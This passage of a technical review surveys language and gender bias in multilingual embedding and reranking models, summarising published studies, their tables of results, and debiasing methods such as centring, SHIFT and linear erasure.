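Multilingual-E5 favoured the query's language almost as strongly as the word-matching formula BM25, which can hardly match texts across languages. Nomic-embed-text-v2 spread its results almost evenly across languages. It also ranked more of the relevant passages in the top 100 (88.6%, compared with 77.5% for multilingual-E5). Still, 77.5% is fairly high for an encoder with such a strong preference. The top 100 has room for relevant passages that rank below many irrelevant ones, so a test that counts this many results can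 miss much of the bias.

XLM-R was also biased towards the query's language. When the right document was in another language, it tended to return documents in English and, surprisingly, Vietnamese, and returned too few in Chinese and Russian. But its recall on mMARCO was only 1.6%, because it hadn't been trained to compare whole texts, so its biases are a poor guide to those of encoders built for search.

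Translation also provided evidence that suggests language bias. Goworek and colleagues used Japanese queries to search for English articles in CLIRMatrix, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The correct articles were already in English, and the results were notably good when all the others were translated into English too. They conclude that articles in other languages had sometimes outranked the correct ones because of their language. However, translation isn't a clean test of bias. English versions of the documents raised multilingual-E5's recall from 77.5% to 94.7% on mMARCO but lowered it from 48.3% to 19.5% on CLIRMatrix, where the English text came from machine translation.

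### Thai and English job titles

Laosaengpha and colleagues tested encoders on data from a Thai recruitment website. Given a job title, each encoder had to find its synonyms among 16,905 Thai and 17,684 English titles. The researchers first searched each language separately and then combined the two pools.

| Encoder | Recall, Thai pool | Recall, English pool | Recall, combined pool | Divergence |
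|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 65.6% | 64.5% | 41.6% | 3.95 |
| LaBSE | 60.4% | 61.5% | 47.5% | 1.96 |

BGE-M3 did better than LaBSE on each separate pool but worse on the combined one, where titles in the query's language dominated its results. Part of the fall in recall is unrelated to language bias, because combining the pools adds correct synonyms while the measure still considers only the top ten results. Even the study's own encoder, with a divergence of just 0.39, fell from about 80% on the separate pools to 64%. The reversal between BGE-M3 and LaBSE is better evidence of bias than the fall in recall, because the added synonyms affected both models.

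The exact size of the divergence is less informative. If the correct answers are evenly split between the two languages and a search returns 99 documents in one language and one in the other, the divergence is only 1.61. An average of 3.95 therefore probably reflects many queries that returned no results in one language, in which case it depends on the number used in place of zero.

The ranking of the two encoders also changed with the texts. BGE-M3 had a divergence of 0.06 and LaBSE 0.32 on general Thai–English translations, compared with 0.04 and 0.24 on question answering. Perhaps language matters more in a job title because its few words carry less information about meaning. A company can't assume that an encoder with little language bias on a public benchmark will have little on the company's own documents.

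### Fact-check retrieval

Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, studied systems that match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. They tested embeddings only for "retrieval bias", the tendency to return certain claims too often whatever the post is about. They measured language bias in generative models that judged whether a post and a claim matched, so those results are not evidence of a language preference in embeddings. With no further explanation of the task, Qwen3 14B scored 9.2 points lower on average when its instructions were in the language of the texts instead of English.

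An encoder can seem biased toward English if a few documents lie close to almost every query and happen to be in English. In the embedding test, Multilingual E5 ranked a fragment of JavaScript code first for 12 different posts, and no real claim ranked first for as many. Counting how often each document appears in the results would expose this problem.

### Rerankers

Rerankers don't compare separate embeddings, so their language preferences can't be attributed to the geometry of an embedding space. In April 2026, *All Languages Matter* reported that rerankers from the BGE and Qwen3 families favored English and the query's language, using questions in 13 languages. For each question, BGE-M3 retrieved 50 Wikipedia passages and the reranker chose five. For the BGE reranker, the paper gives the combined share of English and the query's language as around 60% in one place and more than 70% in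 another.

These shares describe the whole pipeline, not just the reranker, because BGE-M3 had already selected the 50 candidates. English Wikipedia also has more text than the other editions.

To test whether the preference was justified, the study grouped the 50 candidates by language, generated an answer from each group and kept the best answer. This raised the average answer score of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.9 to 63.6, and the best answers came from many languages, so there were useful passages in languages the reranker neglected. But choosing the best of several attempts would raise the score even if no language were better than another, so the 14.7-point gain overstates how much the bias lowers the score.

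### How much comes from English-heavy training?

Multilingual-e5-large favours documents in the query's language, not English documents regardless of the query. On XQuAD, which includes Chinese and Hindi, it preferred the query-language version for 99.92% of the 14,280 questions. Even if all of the roughly 11 exceptions were among the 1,190 Hindi questions, the rate for Hindi would still be about 99%.

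This behaviour more likely comes from how developers pair texts in training. *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024) examined two versions of multilingual BERT, one trained on English questions with English answers and the other on questions in several languages, each with an answer in the same language. Both strongly favoured answers in the query's language. Adding more languages is therefore not enough to remove the bias if the two texts in a pair always share a language, because encoding the language still lowers the contrastive loss.

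English can nevertheless sit at the centre of the embedding space, where its texts match those in every other language well, while the other languages match each other poorly. Suppose the language coordinate is −0.6 for German, 0 for English and 0.6 for French. A German query about visas, (0.8, 0, −0.6), has a cosine of 0.8 with an English document about visas, (1, 0, 0), but only 0.28 with a French one, (0.8, 0, 0.6). An irrelevant German document scores 0.36, so it outranks the French document but not the English one.

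On CLIRMatrix, a fine-tuned version of Nomic found the relevant document for 94.6% of English queries with Chinese documents, but for only 79.6% of Arabic queries with Russian documents. Both pairs cross language families and scripts, so distance between the languages does not obviously explain the gap. Relatedness does matter in general, though. In Nomic's results on mMARCO, recall had a rank correlation of 0.71 with how closely related the query and document languages were.

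*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* provides more direct evidence by translating retrieved documents into the query's language, ranking them again and recording how far they rise. A large rise suggests that a document's original language had lowered its rank. English documents had close to the highest possible preference score whatever the query's language. Documents in Romance languages also scored fairly well for queries in other Romance languages, while scores for Korean, Japanese and Chinese documents fell more when the query was in another language. Translation errors can affect these scores, since a bad translation may keep a document from rising.

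English-heavy training could therefore plausibly explain English's central position, but it can't explain why Hindi queries favour Hindi documents. None of these studies retrained the same encoder with a different share of English, so their results can't show how much of the bias each cause produces.

### From retrieved documents to citations

A language model can have its own language preference when choosing which retrieved document to rely on. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and altered a fact in the English article so that the two disagreed. GPT-5.5 cited the non-English article for 89.9% of questions in that article's language, but for only 19.7% of the same questions in English.

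Ki and colleagues then tested whether embedding similarity explained such choices in three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. They used each model's own embeddings to calculate how much closer the question was to the article in the same language than to the other article. They then correlated this difference with whether the model cited the article in the question's language. Similarity did not reliably predict which article a model cited. Only 5 of the 30 correlations, one for each combination of model, language pair and question language, were positive and statistically significant, and the largest of these was 0.27.

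The correlations depend on variation between questions, so they could miss an effect that is about equally strong for every question. The embeddings also came from generative models rather than encoders trained for search. Every model received both articles, but in a real system a biased encoder may leave one out, so that the language model receives no conflicting information.

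## Methods for reducing language bias

The simplest method is to retrieve the same number of results from each language, without changing the embeddings. This works because encoders often rank documents well within one language even when they compare documents across languages badly. Amiraz and colleagues tested this "balanced retrieval" on their Arabic and English collections, filling the top 20 with the ten best passages in each language. The share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 rose by about 3% to 5% with BGE-M3 and by about 20% with multilingual-E5. Results were only slightly worse when the question and passage were in the same language.

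Fixed quotas work less well when there are many languages or when the collection is unevenly divided among them, a problem that Amiraz and colleagues leave open. With 14 languages, 20 places allow only one or two documents per language, and a language with few documents gets as many places as English, however poor its matches. A reranker or some other method must also merge the separate lists, and rerankers can themselves favour some languages. Other methods change the vectors or the encoder so that documents in all languages can be ranked in a single list.

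### Centring

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, treat a sentence embedding as the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. Averaging many sentences in one language should mostly cancel out their meanings and leave what they share, such as common function words. Centring subtracts the average μ_L of language L from each of its texts:

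x′ = x − μ_L

In the earlier example with visas and taxes, the English documents average (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) and the German ones (0.4, 0.4, −0.6). Centring turns both visa documents into (0.4, −0.4, 0) and both tax documents into (−0.4, 0.4, 0). If the query is centred too, language no longer affects the ranking.

Libovický and colleagues tested how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language was its translation, using 3,000 parallel sentences in six languages. Centring raised the accuracy of mean-pooled vectors from 77.6% to 83.8% for multilingual BERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% for XLM-R. A linear map into the English space, fitted to at most 3,000 translated sentences per language pair, reached 98.3% and 99.6%, respectively. Each search covered only one language, so these results show better matching between languages but don't measure language preference.

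### Removing each language's main directions

*Universal Sentence Representation Learning with Conditional Masked Language Model* (2020) removed one main direction per language from multilingual BERT's vectors, after which search results were spread much more evenly across languages. Yang, Yang and colleagues studied this method further in *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias* (2021). They encoded 10,000 sentences per language and used singular value decomposition to find each language's main directions, along which its vectors extend furthest. They then subtracted each embedding's components along these directions, as Sent-Debias does with gender directions.

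Singular value decomposition doesn't subtract the average first, so the main direction it finds often points in nearly the same direction as the average. In the example with visas and taxes, the two directions are the same and projection gives the same vectors as centring. With real embeddings, centring subtracts the same vector from every text in a language, while projection subtracts more from texts that extend further along the main direction.

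Yang and colleagues applied the method to versions of multilingual BERT trained to match questions with answers. They searched a pool of answers in 11 languages and measured mean average precision, which is 100 when all the correct answers rank first. For a version trained only on questions paired with answers in the same language, removing one direction raised the score from 23.3 to 45.2. Removing up to three more directions made almost no difference.

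Two other versions avoided the bias during training. One trained on batches that each contained a single language, so encoding the language could not help it pick out the right answer. It scored 50.8 without correction. The other trained on questions paired with answers in different languages and scored 62.6. Removing one direction lowered that score to 59.5, and removing four lowered it to 56.5. Yang and colleagues suspect that this encoder's main directions carry meaning needed for the search. Developers should therefore check for a harmful language preference before correcting for one.

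### SHIFT

In SHIFT, published in June 2026, Jang and colleagues estimate the effect of language from translations. They encode N passages in the query's language and their translations into language L, then average the differences:

V_L = (1/N) Σ (translation − original)

The system subtracts a fraction α of this vector from every document in language L before adding it to the index:

z′ = z − αV_L

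Queries and documents in the query's language stay as they are, so searches take no longer than before.

In the example, the German visa document minus the English one is (0, 0, −1.2), and the tax documents give the same difference. With α = 0.5, the German visa document moves from (0.8, 0, −0.6) to (0.8, 0, 0), and its similarity to the English query rises from 0.28 to 0.8. With α = 1, its vector matches the English version's, and the similarity is 1. Even α = 0.1 raises the similarity to 0.38, just above the English tax document's 0.36.

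SHIFT is closely related to centring. The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so with α = 1 the formula becomes

z′ = z − μ_L + μ_query language

SHIFT thus centres each document and then adds back the average of the query's language.

#### Results with English queries

Jang and colleagues measured ranking quality by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). A relevant document at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the total, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. NDCG divides this total by the highest possible total. If the two visa documents rank first and third, the score is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63), or about 0.92, and it rises to 1 if they rank first and second. NDCG@20 counts only the top 20 results.

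The table gives averages over four collections in 6 to 14 languages. Target-language recall again counts only documents in languages other than the query's.

| Encoder | NDCG@20, original | NDCG@20, SHIFT | Target-language recall, original | Target-language recall, SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.633 | 0.737 | 0.540 | 0.694 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 0.737 | 0.752 | 0.691 | 0.730 |
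| llama-nemotron-embed-1b | 0.608 | 0.618 | 0.574 | 0.586 |
| EmbeddingGemma (first version) | 0.758 | 0.765 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.721 | 0.725 | 0.691 | 0.698 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.684 | 0.689 |

Only multilingual-e5-large improved greatly. EmbeddingGemma gained little despite its language preference, probably because it already ranked translations fairly high.

The best α was 0.6 for multilingual-e5-large and 1 for the other five encoders. Jang and colleagues chose these values using the same four collections, so the results are slightly optimistic. However, every α they tried, from 0.1 to 1, improved on the original encoder.

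The three methods differ most clearly on BGE-M3. Centring lowered its average NDCG from 0.715 to 0.703, projection lowered it to 0.711, and SHIFT raised it to 0.717. With α = 1, SHIFT and centring remove the same average difference between languages, so the harm from centring probably comes from removing the part that all English texts share.

Most of these collections contain translations of the same passages. Jang and colleagues also tested English queries on Chinese and Russian documents from NeuCLIR, a collection whose relevance judgments do not rely on translated passages. The average NDCG of the six encoders rose only from 0.473 to 0.484. Multilingual-e5-large again gained the most, from 0.409 to 0.448, while BGE-M3's score fell from 0.472 to 0.470.

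#### Results with other query languages

Some encoders need little correction for English queries but much more for queries in other languages. The next table shows NDCG@20 on Belebele before and after SHIFT.

| Encoder | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.816 → 0.910 | 0.321 → 0.825 | 0.596 → 0.866 | 0.534 → 0.808 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 0.904 → 0.914 | 0.875 → 0.884 | 0.658 → 0.851 | 0.512 → 0.643 |
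| llama-nemotron-embed-1b | 0.688 → 0.700 | 0.597 → 0.661 | 0.461 → 0.605 | 0.629 → 0.668 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.874 → 0.876 | 0.824 → 0.831 | 0.836 → 0.839 | 0.775 → 0.780 |

For these tests, the researchers calculated new vectors and shifted the documents towards each query language in turn. A search engine with users in many languages would need a separate index for each language, or could shift everything towards English. With queries in all the languages, shifting only the documents towards English raised the average NDCG of multilingual-e5-large from 0.521 to 0.695. Shifting the queries as well raised it only to 0.696.

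#### Shifting one language too far

Jang and colleagues also varied α for one language at a time, keeping it at 0.6 for the others. As α rose for Chinese, Hindi or Vietnamese, multilingual-e5-large retrieved more of the relevant documents in that language. But beyond a certain point, it retrieved fewer relevant documents overall.

Suppose the example also includes a French visa document with the same vector as the German one, and the system fully shifts the German documents but not the French ones. The irrelevant German tax document then has a similarity of 0.36 to the English query, while the relevant French document stays at 0.28. A site could use this effect deliberately to give one language more exposure, though the other languages would lose some.

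SHIFT also requires a language label for each document. Jang and colleagues tested automatic labels on five collections with multilingual-e5-large, whose average NDCG was 0.499 without SHIFT. The average rose to 0.613 with correct labels and 0.600 with automatic ones. On NeuCLIR, where only half of the automatic labels were correct, most of the benefit disappeared.

### Suppressing language-related units

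*LANGSAE EDITING* uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding with at most 4,096 active units out of 262,144 and then rebuilds the embedding from them. The method finds units that are active in at least 99.9% of a language's texts, sets them to zero and rebuilds the embedding. This takes about a twentieth as long as encoding the text again.

Rebuilding the embeddings of multilingual-e5-large with some units suppressed raised its NDCG@20, averaged over the query languages, from 0.536 to 0.653 on Belebele and from 0.714 to 0.861 on XQuAD. Rebuilding them without suppressing any units changed the scores by less than 0.01, so nearly all of the gain came from the suppression. Some languages hardly benefited, such as Russian, where the score for queries on Belebele rose only from 0.274 to 0.277.

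### Training on text in several languages

Training can also bring the languages closer together. In *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval pools that combine English with one other language. They took 2,800 English questions with passages that answer them and had GPT-4o translate the passages.

Their training combines two losses. A contrastive loss pulls each English question towards the translated passage that answers it. An alignment loss compares the English passage with its translation, after turning each vector z into a probability distribution over its coordinates:

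P(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The alignment loss is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions (plus a small constant). For distributions P and Q with average M, the divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

It is zero only if P and Q are identical. The table shows how often both language versions of the right XQuAD passage appeared in the top ten, before and after this training.

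| Encoder | Arabic queries, Arabic and English pool | Chinese queries, Chinese and English pool |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-base | 8.9% → 53.5% | 0.5% → 55.9% |
| gte-multilingual-base | 49.6% → 52.1% | 58.8% → 63.1% |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 57.7% → 65.0% | 58.6% → 70.7% |
| BGE-M3 | 65.7% → 68.0% | 63.2% → 68.5% |

As with SHIFT, an E5 model gained by far the most. The new training did little harm to searches within one language. With English questions and passages from XQuAD, jina-embeddings-v3 ranked the right passage first 89.2% of the time before training and 88.9% to 91.2% afterwards, depending on the other language used.

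Both losses seem necessary. Training with the alignment loss alone made jina-embeddings-v3 much worse, perhaps because an encoder can lower that loss by giving all passages similar embeddings.

Hong and colleagues attribute the original problem mainly to a preference for English, but these figures can't establish that. A Chinese query fails the test if either the English or the Chinese version of the passage ranks too low, so an encoder that favors Chinese documents would also fail, by ranking the English version too low. Multilingual-e5-large, a larger model from the same family, does strongly favor documents in the query's language.

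Translated text can also reduce language bias in a specialised field. Laosaengpha and colleagues trained a small encoder on three tasks using data from Thai job postings. Matching Thai job titles with their English translations reduced the encoder's language divergence from 1.20 to 0.40. Classifying titles by field left it at 1.19, so the improvement came from the translations, not just from more job data. Goworek and colleagues also report that contrastive training reduces language bias, and that it helps most when an encoder initially aligns languages poorly.

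### Is the language information gone?

Better rankings don't prove that a method has removed language information. Libovický and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise 73 languages. After centring, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.3% on mean-pooled vectors from multilingual BERT and from 95.0% to 84.6% on those from XLM-R. Guessing would be right less than 2% of the time, so most of the language information was still available.

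This result is surprising, because the theorem behind LEACE implies that ordinary linear probes cannot identify the language better than chance when all languages have exactly the same average. Centring may have left small differences between the averages, which a probe can amplify with large weights. Centring static word vectors did have the predicted effect, reducing the probe's accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, which is chance level for the 44 languages in that test.

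SHIFT aims to remove only part of the average difference between languages. With α = 0.6, the best setting for multilingual-e5-large, 40% of the difference remains. A linear probe could still use it to identify the language, but it outweighs meaning less often in the rankings. *LANGSAE EDITING* also leaves some preference for the query's language. Among the irrelevant results for Chinese queries on Belebele, the share in Chinese fell from 97.7% to 40.4%, but without any preference it would be about 10%.

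*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, to embeddings of German and French summaries of Swiss court cases. The two languages had formed separate clusters, which merged after erasure. Removing the embeddings' main directions instead gave less consistent benefits and strongly reduced scores on the MTEB benchmark.

Removing language information doesn't always improve search. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) studied encoders that match images with text. Linear erasure with LEACE reduced a language classifier's accuracy from at least 99% to chance, but retrieval results changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, about as much as after removing random directions. Tests of nonlinear erasure were inconclusive. Erasure may have made so little difference because an image, unlike a text query, has no language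 that could match the caption's.

For most searches, it is enough to keep relevant documents from ranking below irrelevant ones because of their language. Removing language bias completely would also remove the useful preference for a version of a document that the reader can understand.

### Why language is easier to correct than gender

A passage and its translation have nearly the same meaning, so the difference between their vectors mostly reflects language. It is also fairly clear that both versions should be about equally similar to a query on their topic.

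Gender-swapped sentences don't provide an equivalent comparison. "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse" differ in meaning, so the difference between their embeddings mostly reflects the stated gender rather than any female association of "nurse". Measuring that association in the same way would require a word that means exactly the same as "nurse" but has no link to gender, and no such word exists.

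Translations also keep the topic constant. If a company's German documents are mostly about taxes and its English ones about visas, the difference between their average embeddings reflects topic as well as language. Centring on those averages would remove some of what distinguishes taxes from visas, much as erasing gender can remove information about occupation. However, SHIFT's translated pairs come from the machine-translated mMARCO, so its vectors may partly reflect the style of machine translation.

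## Gender bias in languages other than English

Researchers built most gender tests for English, which rarely marks gender outside pronouns and a few nouns like "waitress". *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) describes two other types of language, and these tests have problems in both. In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish and German, every noun has a gender, and articles and adjectives often change to match it. Genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, have no grammatical gender and use one pronoun for both "he" and "she".

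### Grammar in the association score

Spanish has two words for a nurse, "enfermera" for a woman and "enfermero" for a man, and a translator of an English association test has to choose between them. "Enfermera" will usually lie closer to "ella" (she) and "enfermero" to "él" (he), regardless of any stereotype about nurses. A test that compared "ingeniero" (male engineer) with "enfermera" could therefore show a strong bias even if the text contained no stereotype.

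Grammatical gender also affects the vectors of words for things. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) measured how far Italian word vectors extend along the direction from "lei" (she) to "lui" (he). The masculine noun "secolo" (century) scored 0.073 and the feminine noun "zuppa" (soup) scored −0.079. "Zuppa" probably scored lower because it appears with feminine articles and adjectives, as words for women do. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) found that grammatical gender affects word vectors more than stereotypes do. Reducing every word in the training text to its dictionary form may weaken both effects, but it also discards grammar that a search engine may need.

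### Separating grammar from stereotype

In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019), Zhou, Shi and colleagues estimated a semantic and a grammatical gender direction in Spanish and French word vectors. They derived the semantic direction from pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man), using principal component analysis. They fitted the grammatical direction to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two labelled groups. The grammatical direction predicted the gender of nouns not used to fit it with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

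The two directions had a cosine of 0.389, so they overlapped. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the grammatical part from the semantic direction:

d_s = d_PCA − (d_PCA · d_g) d_g

This removed about 15% of the direction's squared length (0.389²). Most inanimate nouns were then near zero on d_s, but the feminine forms of occupations were farther from zero on the female side than the masculine forms were on the male side.

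To measure this imbalance, they used the WEAT association score s of each form:

b = | |s(masculine form)| − |s(feminine form)| |

If "enfermero" scores 0.1 and "enfermera" scores −0.3, b is 0.2. If grammatical gender moves each score another 0.1 away from zero, the scores become 0.2 and −0.4, and b is still 0.2.

Zhou and colleagues then shifted each pair of forms until both were equally far from zero on d_s. The total imbalance over 58 Spanish occupations fell from 3.69 to 0.31, but the shift almost guarantees this result. A translation test is more independent. Given "good", "doctor" and the feminine adjective "buena", the top-ranked word should be "doctora". On a scale where 1 means that the right word always ranks first, the original vectors scored 0.69 for masculine forms and 0.21 for feminine ones. The best method, which also debiased the English vectors before aligning the two languages,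 scored 0.64 and 0.35.

Some of the imbalance reflects ordinary usage. Spanish speakers also use "abogado" for a lawyer of unspecified gender, so it should lie somewhat closer to "lawyer" than "abogada" does. The imbalance can still make women harder to find in a search.

*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, June 2026) extended this work to four BERT-type models. Xiao and Li placed about 6,000 inanimate nouns per language in neutral templates and in Wikipedia sentences, and estimated the grammatical gender direction in three ways. After removing that direction, they measured how much of the gender gap between inanimate nouns disappeared and how much remained between the words in 100 pairs such as "profesor" and "profesora".

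| Source of the direction | Gap removed, inanimate nouns | Gap kept, occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two averages | 93% | 82% |
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier) | 77% | 80% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 44% | 87% |

The simplest method's success is unsurprising, since removing the difference between two averages makes them equal, apart from sampling error. The paper also defines its measure in two incompatible ways. One definition measures the gap along the removed direction, which would always be zero. The reported figures therefore presumably come from the other definition, which uses a semantic gender direction.

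Xiao and Li conclude that templates give the purest grammatical direction. Templates removed slightly more of the noun gap than Wikipedia sentences in all six combinations of model and language, but Wikipedia sentences gave the better overall balance in three of them.

Both studies examined the vectors of individual words. In a mean-pooled sentence embedding, gendered articles and adjectives could make the effect of grammar larger.

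### Turkish and the missing pronoun

"He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" are both "O bir doktor" in Turkish. Two templates that differ only in the pronoun therefore become the same sentence, and the difference in similarity is zero whatever the model has learned. *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm, 2024) instead uses names such as Mehmet and Zeynep and group words such as "men" and "girls". It adapts WEAT and SEAT into 37 Turkish tests, some about ethnicity, and applies them to four versions of a Turkish BERT, two of multilingual BERT and one of mT5, a multilingual text-generating model.

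The Turkish-only models seemed less biased overall, as one would expect if multilingual models picked up stereotypes from English. But the result depended on the wording, since the Turkish-only models showed bias only with names, while the multilingual models showed more bias with group words. The names may have been too rare in the multilingual training data.

A model can also learn a stereotype from Turkish text alone. In a test of whether women's names lie closer to words for incompetence than men's names do, the effect size was 0.74 in a smaller Turkish-only model and 1.05 in a larger one, though only the second was clearly significant. Caglidil and colleagues question whether SEAT suits such models. None of the seven models tested is an encoder trained to compare sentences.

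### Do English stereotypes reach other languages?

Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.45 between the gender associations of occupations in English and Spanish word vectors. "Nurse" and "mathematician" each leaned toward the same gender in English as in Spanish, but "chef" did not. The vectors came from separate English and Spanish text, so the correlation probably reflects similar workforces and beliefs rather than stereotypes passed from one language to the other.

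Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether aligning the word vectors of one language with those of another changes their bias. They used 257 pairs of occupation words and the score

inBias = (1/N) Σ |dist(Mᵢ, male words) − dist(Fᵢ, female words)|

where Mᵢ and Fᵢ are the masculine and feminine forms of an occupation, and dist is 1 minus the average cosine.

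| Language | Original | Aligned to English | Aligned to Spanish | Aligned to German | Aligned to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.083 | – | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Spanish | 0.080 | 0.089 | – | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| German | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.072 | – | 0.081 |
| French | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.078 | – |

Alignment to English raised the score of all three other languages, though the increase was significant only for Spanish. Alignment to a language with grammatical gender always lowered the score.

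These changes may have little to do with gender. Rotating the vectors would preserve every cosine within a language, so the alignment must also have stretched or compressed the space. Moving all the vectors closer together would lower the score even if the relative bias stayed the same. A low score can also accompany a poor alignment. When Zhao and colleagues aligned English to Turkish, the English score fell to 0.059, but word translation was only 53% accurate, compared with roughly 70% to 87% among the four European languages.

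Occupation classifiers provide some evidence that the effect is real. Zhao and colleagues collected Spanish biographies and measured the average difference in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation. It was 6.6 percentage points with the original vectors, 7.1 after alignment to English, 5.5 after alignment to German and 4.3 after alignment to French. Results were less consistent when they trained a classifier on English biographies and adapted it to Spanish. With gender-balanced data, the gap was 8.0 points when they aligned Spanish to English and 4.5 when they aligned English to Spanish. With unbalanced data, aligning Spanish to English gave the slightly smaller gap, 2.8 points compared with 3.5.

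*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison, tested 24 generative models in 30 European languages, using translations of English sentences that illustrate 16 stereotypes. For example, "I am emotional" has two Slovak versions, "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman, and the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigns to them. If a translation had only one form, they added "he said" or "she said", or "the man said" or "the woman said" where the pronouns would not work.

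Models often prefer masculine forms whatever the topic. To correct for this, Rowe and colleagues divided the average preference for masculine forms in sentences about male stereotypes by the average in sentences about female stereotypes. A ratio above 1 indicates stereotyping even if the model prefers masculine forms in both sets of sentences.

Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently across models and languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models stereotyped more, and models generally stereotyped more in languages they officially support. This suggests that models learn stereotypes as they get better at a language, but it doesn't show which language the stereotypes come from. All the sentences came from one English list. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that this list may reflect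 the norms of English-speaking countries and miss local stereotypes.

### Job titles in multilingual sentence encoders

García-Sardiña and colleagues tested sentence encoders directly. They translated a set of English job titles into masculine and feminine forms in four languages, then used each form as a query to rank the same pool of titles. An encoder unaffected by the form would return the same ranking twice. They compared the rankings S and T with a version of rank-biased overlap:

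RBO = (1/k) Σ |top d of S ∩ top d of T| / d

where d runs from 1 to k, the length of the list. Identical rankings score 1, and two random orderings of a long list score about 0.5. The table covers three of the five encoders, with a pool of masculine titles. Ranking quality is mean average precision over the four languages, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Encoder | German | Spanish | French | Portuguese | Ranking quality |
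|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.939 | 0.924 | 0.390 |
| Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder, large | 0.925 | 0.914 | 0.944 | 0.929 | 0.359 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0.338 |

MiniLM was the least affected by gender in three of the four languages. This may be because its developers used the English-teacher method, which moves "abogado" and "abogada" towards the same vector, since both translate as "lawyer". But MiniLM was also the worst at ranking relevant titles.

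The overlap score barely reflects the order of the top results, which matter most to a user. In a pool of 2,000 titles, completely rearranging the first 20 would lower it by less than 0.01. The study also has no baseline, such as the change in ranking after a harmless rewording.

For example, when given "abogado" (male lawyer), multilingual-e5-base returned two assistant or associate positions among the top 20, and the rest were mostly legal specialisms. For "abogada" (female lawyer), it returned eight junior positions, including an internship. García-Sardiña and colleagues chose this pair because it had the lowest overlap in Spanish, so it is not typical. Still, a female lawyer using such a system would see more junior jobs.

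*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) found a related effect in two other sentence encoders, LASER and LaBSE. It compared neutral English sentences with their masculine and feminine translations, and in many languages one of the two was significantly closer to the English. For LaBSE, the exceptions were Romanian, Lithuanian, Swedish and Tamil.

### Removing an English gender direction

A developer with gender labels only in English might estimate a gender direction from English embeddings and remove it from every language. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested this approach in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, using biographies in English, French and Spanish. They took mean-pooled embeddings from multilingual BERT and removed gender with 100 rounds of nullspace projection. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for gender.

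| Biographies | Before removal | Probe trained on English | After removing English directions | After removing the language's own directions | Always guessing male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 97.8% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 72.5% | 72.6% |

A gender probe trained on English text works well in French and Spanish, but removing the gender directions found in English leaves nearly all the gender information in both languages. This can happen if, for example, the first coordinate of an embedding marks gender in both English and French, the second only in English and the third only in French. A French text about a woman might then have the vector (1, 0, 1), and one about a man (−1, 0, −1). An English probe that adds the first two coordinates classifies both texts correctly. Removing those coordinates leaves (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), which a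 French probe can still tell apart.

Gonen and colleagues found directions that fit this explanation. The first English and French directions had a cosine of 0.78 with each other, the second pair 0.60 and the third 0.45, while the average absolute cosine over all pairs was only 0.04. The French-only directions could plausibly come from grammatical agreement, since "born" in French is "né" for a man and "née" for a woman, but Gonen and colleagues didn't test this.

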